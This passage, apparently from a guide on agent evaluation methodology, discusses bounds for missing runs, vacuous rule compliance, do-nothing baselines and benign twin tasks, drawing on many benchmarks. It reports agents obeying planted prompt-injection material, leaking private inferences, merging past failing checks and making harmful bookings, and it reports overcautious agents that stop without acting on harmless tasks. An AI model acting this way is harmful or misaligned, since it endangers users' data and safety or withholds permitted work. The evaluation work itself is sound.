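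Retries can also make a biased sample more biased. In the version of the reminder example where the calendar deletes old entries, 20 of Model B's 50 needed reminders arrive, but only 2 of its 20 redundant ones do. Suppose the evaluator allows up to five tries in each situation and Model B makes the same decision every time. If each try at a needed reminder has a 40% chance of working, about 46 of the 50 arrive. Still only 2 redundant reminders arrive, because the other 18 refer to deleted entries and fail on every try. The redundant share of delivered reminders falls from 9% to 4%, although 29% of the reminders Model B attempts are redundant.

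Evaluators can limit this problem by rerunning only failures that the model did not cause. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer while their environment changes, set its rules for reruns in a table before the runs began. If the model's provider rejects a request before the agent has acted, or the application becomes unreadable, the evaluators replace the run. If the agent uses all 48 actions without success, the run counts as a failure. Setting the rules in advance also prevents evaluators from rerunning results they dislike.

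### Bounds for unknown outcomes

An evaluator who doesn't know what the missing runs would have contained can calculate the lowest and highest rates they allow. The reasoning starts by splitting the rate into two parts:

Share of runs with a fault = (fault rate in observed runs × share observed) + (fault rate in missing runs × share missing)

The data provide everything except the fault rate in the missing runs, which must lie between 0 and 1. If there are *N* runs, *k* of them have a known fault and *u* have an unknown outcome, the true share therefore lies between

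*k* / *N* and (*k* + *u*) / *N*

The width of this range is *u* / *N*, the share of runs that are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the method to 1989 work by Charles Manski and calls it agnostic because it assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing.

The formula applies to the share of runs with at least one fault. An upper bound on the average number of faults per run also requires a limit on how many faults a run can contain.

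Suppose the evaluator wants to know how many redundant reminders Model B would have delivered with working tools. In 100 situations, it delivered 8, and the log records only that another 42 calls failed. Its rate with working tools could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if none of the failed calls was redundant, to 50%, if all of them were. Model A's calls all worked, so its rate is known to be 10%. Because that falls within Model B's range, the evaluator can't tell which model has better judgment.

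Other facts about the test can narrow the range. The user needed a reminder in only 60 situations, and 20 of those reminders arrived. With at most one reminder per situation, at most 40 of the 42 failed calls were for needed reminders, so at least 2 were for redundant ones. The user had already acted in 40 situations, and 8 redundant reminders arrived, so at most 32 of the failed calls were for redundant reminders. The range is therefore 10% to 40%, which means Model B tried to send at least as many redundant reminders as Model A.

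Reading the failed calls helps more. If the evaluator can read 35 of the 42 and finds that 10 were redundant, the range is 18% to 25%, which is entirely above Model A's rate. If the log shows which situation each failed call came from, the evaluator can calculate the exact rate, which is 20%.

These calculations assume that all 30 of Model B's silent runs were deliberate. If some were silent because an earlier step failed, such as looking up the user's contact details, their outcomes are also unknown and the range is wider.

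Bounds are most useful when few outcomes are missing. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, one model had a single missing response among 500, which put its accuracy between 51.4% and 51.6%. The bounds treat only responses lost to technical failures as unknown. Invalid answers count as wrong under both bounds, which is right for a test of accuracy. In a count of redundant reminders, however, a malformed call should count as unknown, because the reminder inside it may have been needed or redundant.

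Bounds can sometimes settle a question even when many answers are missing. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), one model had 185 of its 8,640 answers cut off at the length limit, which affected 144 groups of six related tasks. The model did not get all six tasks fully correct in any group, and this would hold even if every missing answer were correct, because each group contained an observed mistake.

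When many runs are missing, the bounds may show that a comparison is uninformative. In Seip and Hein (2026), *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, the agent EvoCUA chose a particular product in 21.3% of valid runs under one condition and 70.6% under another, but 38.4% and 30.0% of the runs in this setting, respectively, were invalid. The first rate could be as high as 50.9% and the second as low as 51.0%, so the difference could shrink from 49 percentage points to 0.1. Seip and Hein call these bounds "effectively uninformative" and rely on other settings with fewer invalid runs.

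In the Era benchmark, three missing runs leave the order of the top two models uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate across all 123 runs is between 21.1%, if none of its missing runs would have been violations, and 23.6%, if all of them would have been. GPT-6 Astra answered every time and had a rate of 22.0%, which falls within that range. The range accounts only for the missing runs, so the evaluator has to report the uncertainty due to chance separately, with a confidence interval.

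### Rules that an inactive agent satisfies

Some evaluations check whether an agent followed a list of rules. An agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. It also satisfies conditional rules such as "if you send a reminder, check first that the user needs it", because it never sends a reminder. This is vacuous compliance, in which an agent meets a rule about an action only because it didn't take that action.

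In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 358 tasks with instructions about how to do the work, such as editing only certain files, reproducing a bug before fixing it or reporting the commands used. Agents complied most often with rules about dependencies (72.4%), security (68.7%) and the scope of changes (66.6%). These rules often prohibit or limit actions, and Zhu and colleagues note that caution is frequently enough to satisfy them. Compliance was lowest for rules about reporting (41.0%), which require the agent to produce something. The figures for dependencies and security are less reliable because each is based on only 49 rules.

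An agent could even satisfy the whole list without fixing the code. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in a harness called OpenCode, passed every check on 12.5% of the tasks it failed, about the same share as on the tasks it completed. Zhu and colleagues warn that passes on failed tasks may include "satisfied prohibitions or vacuously true conditional checks", but they don't report how many do. Some of these agents may have followed every instruction and still written a faulty fix.

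A common remedy is to score a rule only where it applies. *RF-Agent* (2026), about an agent that searches radio frequencies for signals, measures violations of each obligation only in episodes where the obligation arose and the agent had the resources to meet it. When the task's requirements changed, the agent broke the rule to retry in all 132 such episodes. Including episodes with nothing to retry would have lowered the violation rate.

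The remedy depends on how the evaluator defines the cases where a rule applies. *Executable Boundary Contracts for Sound Event Traces* (2026) evaluates software that detects when sounds occur in a recording. One of its rules requires a real sound near every sound the software reports. The paper scores this rule only at moments when the software reports something, and gives the full score of one if there are none. Software that never reports anything would therefore get a perfect score on this rule. Reporting the number of cases behind each score would expose the problem, and so would leaving the score blank when there are no cases.

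For a prohibition, the evaluator can avoid this by using the task to determine where the rule applies. In the example, the rule against redundant reminders applies in the 40 situations where the user has already acted, whatever the model does. Model A delivers a redundant reminder in 10 of them (25%) and Model B in 8 (20%). Both models now have the same denominator, but Model B still looks better because its failed calls count as compliance. Counting every attempted reminder, delivered or not, corrects this: Model A breaks the rule in 25% of the 40 situations and Model B in 50%.

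## Pairing quality measures with success measures

An inactive agent can have few inappropriate outputs, so a quality measure is hard to interpret without a success measure. An evaluator can report the two side by side, measure quality only in successful runs, or combine them in a single score.

### Success and cleanliness in one table

Runs fall into four groups, depending on whether they complete the task and whether they contain a fault. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) publish enough figures in *SkillSafetyBench* to count the runs in each group. They gave coding agents 155 harmless requests but planted misleading material in the instructions and files the agents consulted. In one case, GPT-5.5 hid a portal password inside a web page the user had requested. A program checked each run for the unsafe behavior, and a separate check showed whether the agent had completed the original task.

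The table covers two models in the same harness, Codex. One can calculate the counts from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.5, clean | GPT-5.5, unsafe | MiniMax-M2.7, clean | MiniMax-M2.7, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 43 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| Task not completed | 47 | 42 | 88 | 40 |

MiniMax-M2.7 has a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.5, 34% against 42%. But the unsafe rate does not measure task completion, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed only 27 tasks while GPT-5.5 completed 66. The success rate ignores unsafe actions, so it gives GPT-5.5 full credit for 23 runs in which it completed the task but also did something unsafe. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks without unsafe actions, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed 10%.

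MiniMax-M2.7 was unsafe less often only in runs where it didn't complete the task (31% against 47%). In completed runs it was unsafe more often (44% against 35%), but there were only 27 such runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A run can also fail without unsafe behavior for reasons other than the agent's restraint. In one GPT-5.5 run, the provider's safety filter stopped the agent before it finished, and the benchmark recorded the attack as unsuccessful.

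Publishing both the success rate and the fault rate helps, but these two numbers don't determine the four counts. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed and *f* the share with a fault, the share that are both successful and clean lies between

max(0, *s* − *f*) and min(*s*, 1 − *f*)

GPT-5.5 completed 66 tasks and was unsafe in 65 runs. From those totals alone, the number of tasks it completed safely could be anything from 1 to 66. The evaluator also has to publish the count for one of the four combinations of success or failure with safe or unsafe behavior, so that readers can work out the other three.

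### Reporting quality and success side by side

The two rates can come from different tasks. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave models the same tools for 750 questions that required a tool and 250 control questions that they could answer directly. When a question required a tool, the simulated tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably memorized, so the answer showed whether the model had used the result.

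Every response to the 750 questions gets exactly one label:

Clean tool use + skipped tool + ignored result + fabricated output = 100%

On the control questions, Soni measures how often the model calls a tool anyway.

| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped tool | Unnecessary tool use on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
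| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 77.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B looks at least as good as Grok-4.3, the leader in clean tool use, if we measure only unnecessary tool use. Its clean tool use alone makes it look similar to Llama-3.1-70B, which called a tool on more than three quarters of the questions that needed none.

Using the two measures together also exposes failed tool calls. Soni counts a tool as skipped if the model produced no valid call that ran, so a malformed call lowers the score when the question requires a tool. On a control question, the automatic classifier records unnecessary use only if a call ran, so a malformed call does not count. A model whose calls all failed would therefore have an unnecessary-use rate of zero but would be counted as skipping every tool it needed. Soni ran 22 models and left 3 out of the main ranking, including 2 that wrote answers resembling tool calls without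 cleanly executing any. Models like those 2 are the most likely to look restrained because their calls fail.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ATP-Bench*, pair faults with omissions. Their benchmark asks models to write answers that mix text and images, such as a recipe with pictures of the steps. To add an image, the model writes a tool call that cites a supplied picture, searches the web, generates or edits a picture, or draws a chart with code. A language model then judges the calls without running them, using two measures:

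- Tool-call success rate = calls that are necessary, correct, well placed and properly formatted / all calls
- Missed images = the number of places in an answer where the model should have called a tool but wrote only text

This success rate is stricter than the execution rate, because a call that works can still produce an unnecessary image. Bad judgment and bad formatting both lower it, so a low value doesn't show which is the problem.

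The researchers also ran the tool calls for 100 answers per model. People counted the inappropriate and missing images in the finished answers and scored each model on a five-point scale. The table shows six of the ten models. Its first column of numbers comes from the full benchmark, and the other three from the human evaluation.

| Model | Tool-call success rate | Inappropriate images | Missed images | Human score |
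|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8% | 0.82 | 0.06 | 3.89 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 0.78 | 0.39 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.9% | 1.59 | 0.34 | 3.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.1% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2.14 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 18.3% | 0.27 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 10.1% | 0.08 | 1.37 | 1.26 |

Of the ten models, InternVL3.5-14B had the fewest inappropriate images, but also the most missed images and the lowest score. Liu and colleagues attribute its poor result mainly to failed tool calls. They warn that fewer inappropriate images don't imply a higher success rate, because a malformed call produces no image. Models with more inappropriate images tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 across the ten.

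This is a clear published case of failed calls making a model look better on an ordinary quality measure. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody knows how many of the missing images would have been inappropriate. The results also don't include the number of delivered images, so readers can't calculate what share of them was inappropriate.

The two weakest models delivered little for different reasons. LLaMA-3.2-11B often wrote no tool calls, while InternVL3.5-14B sometimes wrote a great many, few of them valid. In the equation for inappropriate outputs per task, LLaMA's problem was mostly a low number of attempts (*a*), and InternVL's was a low execution rate (*e*).

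A judge that reads tool calls without running them may not notice this. On a sample of 800 questions, InternVL's tool-call success rate was 7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% with GPT-5. The count of missed images has a similar weakness. Before anyone ran the calls, InternVL missed slightly fewer images per answer than Qwen2.5-VL-72B (1.62 against 1.68). In the finished answers, it missed almost three times as many (1.37 against 0.48). The judges and samples differed, but a likely reason is that a malformed call appears to supply an image when read as text but produces none when run. Evaluators should therefore count omissions in the finished answers.

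An assistant that offers help unasked can fail when it makes an offer or when it carries one out. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, simulated a phone on which an assistant watches a user and proposes tasks. For example, it might offer to add soap to a shopping list after a roommate writes that they have run out. If the simulated user accepts, the assistant carries out the task. The researchers report three rates:

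- Proposal rate = turns with a proposal / all turns
- Acceptance rate = accepted proposals / all proposals
- Success rate = goals achieved / all goals

The table adds the share of proposals that the user rejected outright. Each model attempted 143 scenarios four times.

| Model | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Rejected outright | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 7.8% | 42.0% |
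| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 7.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 3.0% |

Nathani and colleagues treat a lower proposal rate as better, because frequent proposals can annoy users. By that measure, Gemma 3 4B ranks second of the seven models they tested, just behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 ranks last. Gemma also has the lowest share of outright rejections. But the user set aside about three quarters of its proposals to look for more information, and later accepted few of them. Claude succeeds 14 times as often as Gemma, although both propose rarely.

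The acceptance rate doesn't measure task success either. The user accepts a proposal before the assistant acts on it, so later failures can't lower the rate. Users accepted most of Qwen 3 4B's proposals, but the model often failed to carry them out. When the researchers made tools fail at random, with a probability of up to 40%, proposal and acceptance rates stayed stable for every model. Claude still succeeded in 40% to 45% of runs, while Llama 3.2 3B's success rate dropped to 8%.

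### Counting faults only in helpful responses

Side-by-side rates don't show whether the faults occur in the runs that are useful. A conditional rate does, because it covers only those runs. An example comes from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether agents reveal private information in the last step of a task, such as writing an email. Its leakage rate is the share of all responses that reveal something sensitive. The benchmark also has an adjusted rate:

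Adjusted leakage rate = helpful responses that leak / all helpful responses

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Privacy in Action* that the adjustment removes cases where leakage is low only because the agent gave no response or an irrelevant one. Tang and colleagues use the same idea when they compare safe and unsafe choices among the phone agents' relevant actions.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used both leakage rates to test MOSAIC, a training method that teaches agents to plan, check for risks, and then act or refuse. A judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

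| Model | Leakage | Adjusted leakage | Mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, before training | 0.38 | 0.42 | 2.61 |
| Phi-4, after training | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.90 |

Leakage fell by 0.06 in both models. In Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness rose and adjusted leakage fell even more than leakage did, so the model leaked less often in the responses that were useful. In Phi-4, adjusted leakage barely changed and helpfulness fell.

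A rough calculation shows how much of Phi-4's improvement could come from giving fewer helpful responses. If *h* is the share of responses that are helpful, then

Leakage = *h* × adjusted leakage + (1 − *h*) × leakage among unhelpful responses

If unhelpful responses never leak, the proportion of helpful responses, *h*, is leakage divided by adjusted leakage, which is about 90% before training (0.38 / 0.42) and 78% after (0.32 / 0.41). If helpful responses had kept leaking at the old rate of 0.42, this drop in *h* alone would have lowered leakage from 0.38 to about 0.33, roughly five sixths of the improvement. The exact fraction depends on how often unhelpful responses leak, but Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that most of the reduction coincides with less helpful responses. Each model's result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not recur.

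The adjustment also reverses the ranking of two models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked less often than Phi-4 across all responses (0.32 against 0.38), but more often when only helpful responses are counted (0.48 against 0.42).

In other cases, the adjusted rate confirms an improvement. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt that makes an agent list each piece of information it is about to share and judge whether sharing it is appropriate. GPT-4o's leakage fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, and its adjusted leakage fell almost as much, from 33.6% to 9.2%. Mean helpfulness also fell, from 2.69 to 2.45, but this drop can't explain such a large reduction in leakage among helpful responses.

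Readers comparing adjusted rates from different papers should check how each paper defines "helpful". Agarwal and colleagues include scores of at least 2, while the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper requires a score above 2. If scores are whole numbers, only responses rated 3 would meet Wang and colleagues' threshold.

### When a conditional rate misleads

A conditional rate may cover easier tasks for one model than for another, as can also happen when runs with failed calls are discarded. Suppose half of 100 tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents leak private information in 10% of the easy tasks they complete and 50% of the hard ones. An agent that completes all 100 tasks leaks in 30% of them. An agent whose tool calls fail on every hard task completes only the easy ones and leaks in 10% of those. The second agent looks three times as careful, although both make the same choices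 in the tasks they both complete.

The bias can also make a safer model look worse. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the MOSAIC instructions and a tool for refusing, without any training, and tested it on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests. Its refusal rate rose from 0% to 92%, and its average harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. But among the 8% of requests it did not refuse, the harm score rose from 0.31 to 0.67. The model probably completed these requests because it didn't recognize them as harmful. A reader who saw only the conditional score would conclude that the safeguards had made GPT-4o twice as harmful.

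Conditioning on task completion also leaves fewer cases. Jin and colleagues report unsafe behavior among completed tasks separately for each of six types of risk. For MiniMax-M2.7 in the harness Claude Code, the rate for one type is 100%, but Jin and colleagues advise caution because the model completed only three tasks of that type. The 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 44% to 100%. (This and the intervals below use Wilson's method, which works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.) In Codex, the same model has a rate of 0% for another type, based on two completed tasks, although it was unsafe in 14 of all 25 cases of that type.

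### Comparing models on tasks both complete

One remedy is to compare two models only on the tasks that both completed, so that neither benefits from failing the hard ones. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) does this for TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks that require agents to gather evidence from documents, images and other files. All 27 models ran in the same harness.

Their quality measure is the share of an agent's calls that either obtain new evidence or prepare for a call that does. They calculate it only for successful runs, so models that solve different tasks are hard to compare. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 162 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, solved 131. Over each model's own successes, the useful share of calls averaged about 48% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 53% for Kimi-K3, so the stronger model looks more wasteful by nearly 5 percentage points. On the 127 tasks that both solved,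 the gap was only 2.6 points. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from the 35 tasks that only Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved, which are likely to be harder.

For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues report the number of shared tasks and an interval for the difference in calls. GPT-6 Astra needed 3.77 fewer calls per task than GPT-6.1 Terra on 158 shared tasks, with an interval from 2.83 to 4.78 fewer. Qwen4-Max needed 0.26 fewer than Qwen3.8-Max on 127 shared tasks, but the interval runs from 2.37 fewer to 2.09 more, so the difference could be due to chance.

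The comparison excludes any task on which a model's tool calls fail, so it measures neither the failures nor what the model was trying to do when they occurred. This removes a third of the benchmark for the two Kimi models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it removes half and leaves 95 tasks. Evaluators therefore need to report the success rate and the number of shared tasks next to the result.

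The method also works poorly for ranking many models. Each pair has its own set of shared tasks, so the pairwise results don't combine into one ranking. A single set shared by all 27 models could contain at most 74 tasks, because the weakest model solved only that many. Evaluators could instead select tasks by a criterion that doesn't depend on the outcome of the run being scored, such as whether the model can complete a task's benign twin.

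### Combining quality and success in one score

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, study a form of leakage in which no single tool result is revealing but several together are. In their main example, an agent preparing an expense report combines a restaurant bill, a calendar entry, a contact card and a search history. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in a report to the user's manager. The researchers tested six models on 1,000 such tasks and summarized each with the harmonic mean of completion and privacy:

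*H* = 2 × *C* × (1 − *L*) / (*C* + 1 − *L*)

*C* is the share of tasks completed and *L* the share in which the response leaks the private conclusion. On average, the models completed 98.0% of tasks and leaked in 88.6%, which leaves 11.4% without a leak. The harmonic mean of 98.0% and 11.4% is 2 × 0.98 × 0.114 / 1.094, or about 20.4%. Their ordinary average would be much higher, at 54.7%.

The harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of its two parts. An agent that completes nothing therefore scores zero, however little it leaks. Failed tool calls had little opportunity to affect this test, because Qiao and colleagues used stored tool results instead of calling live tools.

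A single score still doesn't show which part is low. An agent that completed 11.4% of tasks and leaked in 2.0% would also score 20.4%, although its problem would be nearly the opposite. The score also responds very little to changes in whichever part is already high. If completion in this test fell from 98% to 88% and leakage stayed the same, the agents would fail another 100 of the 1,000 tasks, but the score would drop only from 20.4% to 20.2%.

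Weighting the two parts equally may also not suit every user. Qiao and colleagues compared prompts designed to reduce leakage in four models with reasoning switched on. Telling the models to include only what the task required gave a score of 45.7%, with 94.2% completion and 69.8% leakage. Telling them to follow privacy law and policy gave a lower score, 41.9%, with 99.0% completion and 73.3% leakage. Someone who mainly needs tasks completed might reasonably choose the second prompt despite its lower score.

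The harmonic mean also doesn't depend on whether the completed runs are the ones without leaks. An agent that completes half its tasks and leaks in half scores 50%, even if every completed task contains a leak. When the evaluator has the results of each run, the share of runs that are both successful and clean is a better single number. Empty runs don't count toward it when the task required action, and it is easy to interpret. In SkillSafetyBench, this share is 28% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for MiniMax-M2.7.

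### A table for reporting results

Suppose the evaluator tests Model A and Model B from the reminder example in 1,000 situations, 600 of which call for a reminder, and each model behaves as before. A full report could then look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders attempted | 600 | 700 |
| Execution rate | 100% (99.4–100%) | 40% (36.4–43.7%) |
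| Redundant reminders attempted, per situation | 10% (8.3–12.0%) | 20% (17.6–22.6%) |
| Redundant reminders delivered, per situation | 10% (8.3–12.0%) | 8% (6.5–9.8%) |
| Redundant share of delivered reminders | 17% (13.9–19.9%) | 29% (23.6–34.1%) |
| Needed reminders delivered | 83% (80.1–86.1%) | 33% (29.7–37.2%) |
| Empty runs | 400 | 720 |
| Empty runs after a failed call | 0 | 420 |

The intervals show which differences are large enough to trust. Model B's advantage in redundant reminders per situation is 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 2.5 if the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent. Both models faced the same situations, so the evaluator can estimate the difference better by calculating it within each situation. For TAE-Bench, Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the shared tasks, recalculated the difference each time and reported the range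 of the results.

The table should also state how many times each model attempted each task and how the evaluator combined the attempts. In Nathani and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at least once in four attempts on 60.8% of scenarios, but all four times on only 18.2%.

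## Testing whether a low rate reflects judgment or failure

When a model rarely produces inappropriate outputs but its log also contains failed calls or empty runs, four tests can help an evaluator find out whether the model held back or couldn't act. The evaluator can score an agent that does nothing, which requires no model. They can also run the model on benign twins (harmless versions of the same tasks), which requires extra runs, or repair the failed calls, which sometimes requires extra runs too. The fourth test compares quality with ability and requires results from many models.

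### Scoring an agent that does nothing

The evaluator writes a short program that ends every task with an empty reply, then scores it like any other agent. Its inappropriate-output rate is zero because it delivers nothing, so the evaluator looks at its task success rate instead. Evaluators use task success to identify inactive models, which they can't do if a program that does nothing also scores well on it.

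τ-bench had this problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of its airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking, and the empty agent leaves every booking unchanged without looking up a single rule.

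τ-bench has had successors since then, but the cause of the problem is still instructive, because its grader was strict about wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded conversations through it. A conversation that had passed scored zero once they corrupted one database entry or made a required answer wrong. A grader can reject wrong actions and still accept no action.

The do-nothing score is also a baseline for other scores. In the reminder example, an evaluator who counts silence as correct when the user has already acted would give the do-nothing agent 40%. Model B's 52% is only 12 points higher, while Model A's 80% is 40 points higher.

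An agent can accomplish nothing in several ways, and a grader may score them differently. ComtradeBench's original grader gave 0.648 out of 1 to an empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log. Real models also get credit for submissions with no correct data. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.523 this way, while GPT-4o-mini submitted nothing and scored zero. The evaluator should therefore test the grader with at least an empty reply, an apology, and a well-formed submission with no content.

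*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of records from 15 benchmarks, found an even larger error. An empty submission to WildClawBench received full marks, although the agent had not tried to trick the grader. When the researchers rescored it with a check that the submission was valid, it received no marks.

If the model has to give a verdict, the equivalent test is an agent that always gives the same one. R-Judge asks a model whether a recorded agent run is unsafe, and 52.7% of its runs are. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe runs the model catches). An agent that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

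F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving the same answer for every run beats 5 of 21 real models, although all five can tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe runs and on unsafe runs, so a constant answer scores only 50%.

A do-nothing agent can score high even when the tasks are well designed. Silence is correct in 40 of the 100 reminder situations, and removing those situations would leave no redundant reminders to count. The evaluator can instead report separate results for the 60 situations that require action, where the do-nothing agent scores zero.

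Another solution is to require evidence of work. In *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), agents handle requests across 35 simulated services, such as email and payments. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every applicable check, including checks of the agent's final message. Even when a request requires no change to data, the message must contain the right answer, so an empty reply should pass few tasks, if any.

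A near-zero score for an agent that does nothing shows that the success measure detects complete inactivity. It doesn't explain why a particular model has a low inappropriate-output rate, because most agents do part of a task. In MultiVerse's tasks with missing information, for example, 29.5% of attempts ended without the agent asking the user for something it needed.

### Running benign twins

A benign twin is a copy of a test task with the same steps but without the feature that makes an action wrong. If a model completes the twin, it can carry out the steps, so its restraint on the original task is more likely to be a decision.

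Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, pair each of 212 risky coding tasks with a twin. In one risky task, a failing check blocks a change that the agent has to merge. In the twin, the checks pass. Each agent attempts both versions four times. A risky task counts only if the agent completes its twin in all four runs, and an agent fails a counted task if it causes harm in any of the four risky runs:

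Harm rate = counted tasks with harm in at least one run / counted tasks

The table shows two models in the same harness, Claude Code. One can calculate the counts from the published percentages. The last row is hypothetical and assumes the models caused no harm on the tasks the rule excludes.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Twins completed in all four runs | 110 of 212 | 196 of 212 |
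| Counted tasks with harm | 105 (95.5%) | 139 (70.9%) |
| The same harm as a share of all 212 tasks | 49.5% | 65.6% |

Without the rule, the smaller model could look safer just because it can't do about half the work. Its 95.5% figure is also biased, because Feng and colleagues adjusted the tasks until this model usually caused harm on them in a different harness.

If two agents complete the same share of twins, inability is unlikely to explain a large difference in their harm rates. In the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed 97.2% of the twins, but their harm rates were 24.3% and 63.6%, respectively.

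Requiring four successes is strict. Model B delivers a needed reminder about one time in three, so if its failures are random, it would pass all four runs for only about one twin in 81. Probably none of the 40 situations where the user has already acted would count. The evaluator would then have no rate to report, which is better than reporting a misleadingly low one.

The strict scoring across four runs also makes the results hard to compare with ordinary per-run rates. An agent that completes each twin 90% of the time passes all four runs on 66% of tasks (0.9⁴). If it causes harm in 10% of its risky runs, it fails about 34% of the tasks that count.

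Twins are more informative when the evaluator records how the agent failed them. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, the agent has to book a session in a 40°C hot tub for a spa client whose record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. In the twin, the water is at 32°C and everything else is the same.

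Five configurations of proprietary models made the harmful booking, or its equivalent in other tasks, in at most 3.6% of runs. Their results on the twins differed much more.

| Model and reasoning setting | Harmful action | Twin completed | Stopped without acting on twin | Never finished twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, off | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% | 2.0% |
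| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 41.8% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% | 74.7% |

Three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the twins, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that these three avoided harm partly by not acting. The last two columns separate two kinds of inaction. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 completed most twins and nearly always ended the rest without confirming, which suggests too much caution. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort mostly ran out of steps or gave no valid action.

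High effort appears to reduce GPT-6.1 Sol's harm rate from 3.6% to 0.2%, but 93% of its high-effort runs on the harmful tasks hit the step limit. If the remaining 7% had caused harm at the other setting's rate of 3.6%, the overall rate would have been about 0.25%, so the drop could have happened without any improvement in judgment.

Inability also explains much of the gap in harm rates between two open models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B took the harmful action in 45.8% of runs and OpenCUA-32B in 82.2%, but UI-TARS completed only 60.0% of the twins, against 98.7% for OpenCUA. Dividing each model's harm rate by its completion rate on the twins gives about 76% and 83%, which are much closer. This correction is rough, since it assumes that a model can carry out the harmful action about as often as the harmless one.

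Twins can mislead evaluators if the feature they remove also makes the call fail. In the version of the reminder example where the calendar deletes old entries, a redundant reminder fails because its entry no longer exists. In the twin, the entry still exists, so the reminder arrives and Model B passes. The evaluator then credits Model B with restraint on the risky task, even though it made the call and the call failed. The log of the risky run would show the failed call.

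A failed twin is also ambiguous because V3AST-Bench's checks don't distinguish inability from refusal of a harmless request. Feng and colleagues warn that frequent refusals can shrink the set of tasks counted in the harm rate. Two agents' harm rates may then be based on different tasks, so a fair comparison should use only tasks whose twins both agents completed.

### Repairing failed calls

An evaluator can also correct the form of a failed call without changing its content, to find out what the call would have done. The evaluator can either score the corrected call as if it had worked, or run it and let the agent continue.

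Before repairing invalid outputs, it helps to check how much the repairs could change the result. InjecAgent tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its resistance rate across all 300 cases is 12.3% if every invalid output counts as a successful attack, and 73.7% if every invalid output counts as safe. Repairing the invalid outputs could show which figure is closer to the model's actual rate. o3-mini produced no invalid output, so repairs would not change its result.

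In the reminder example, repairing all 42 of Model B's failed calls raises its redundant reminders from 8 to 20 and its needed ones from 20 to 50. Its low rate of redundant reminders was therefore due to the failed calls. If the repairs had added needed reminders but no redundant ones, the evaluator could have attributed the low rate to Model B's judgment.

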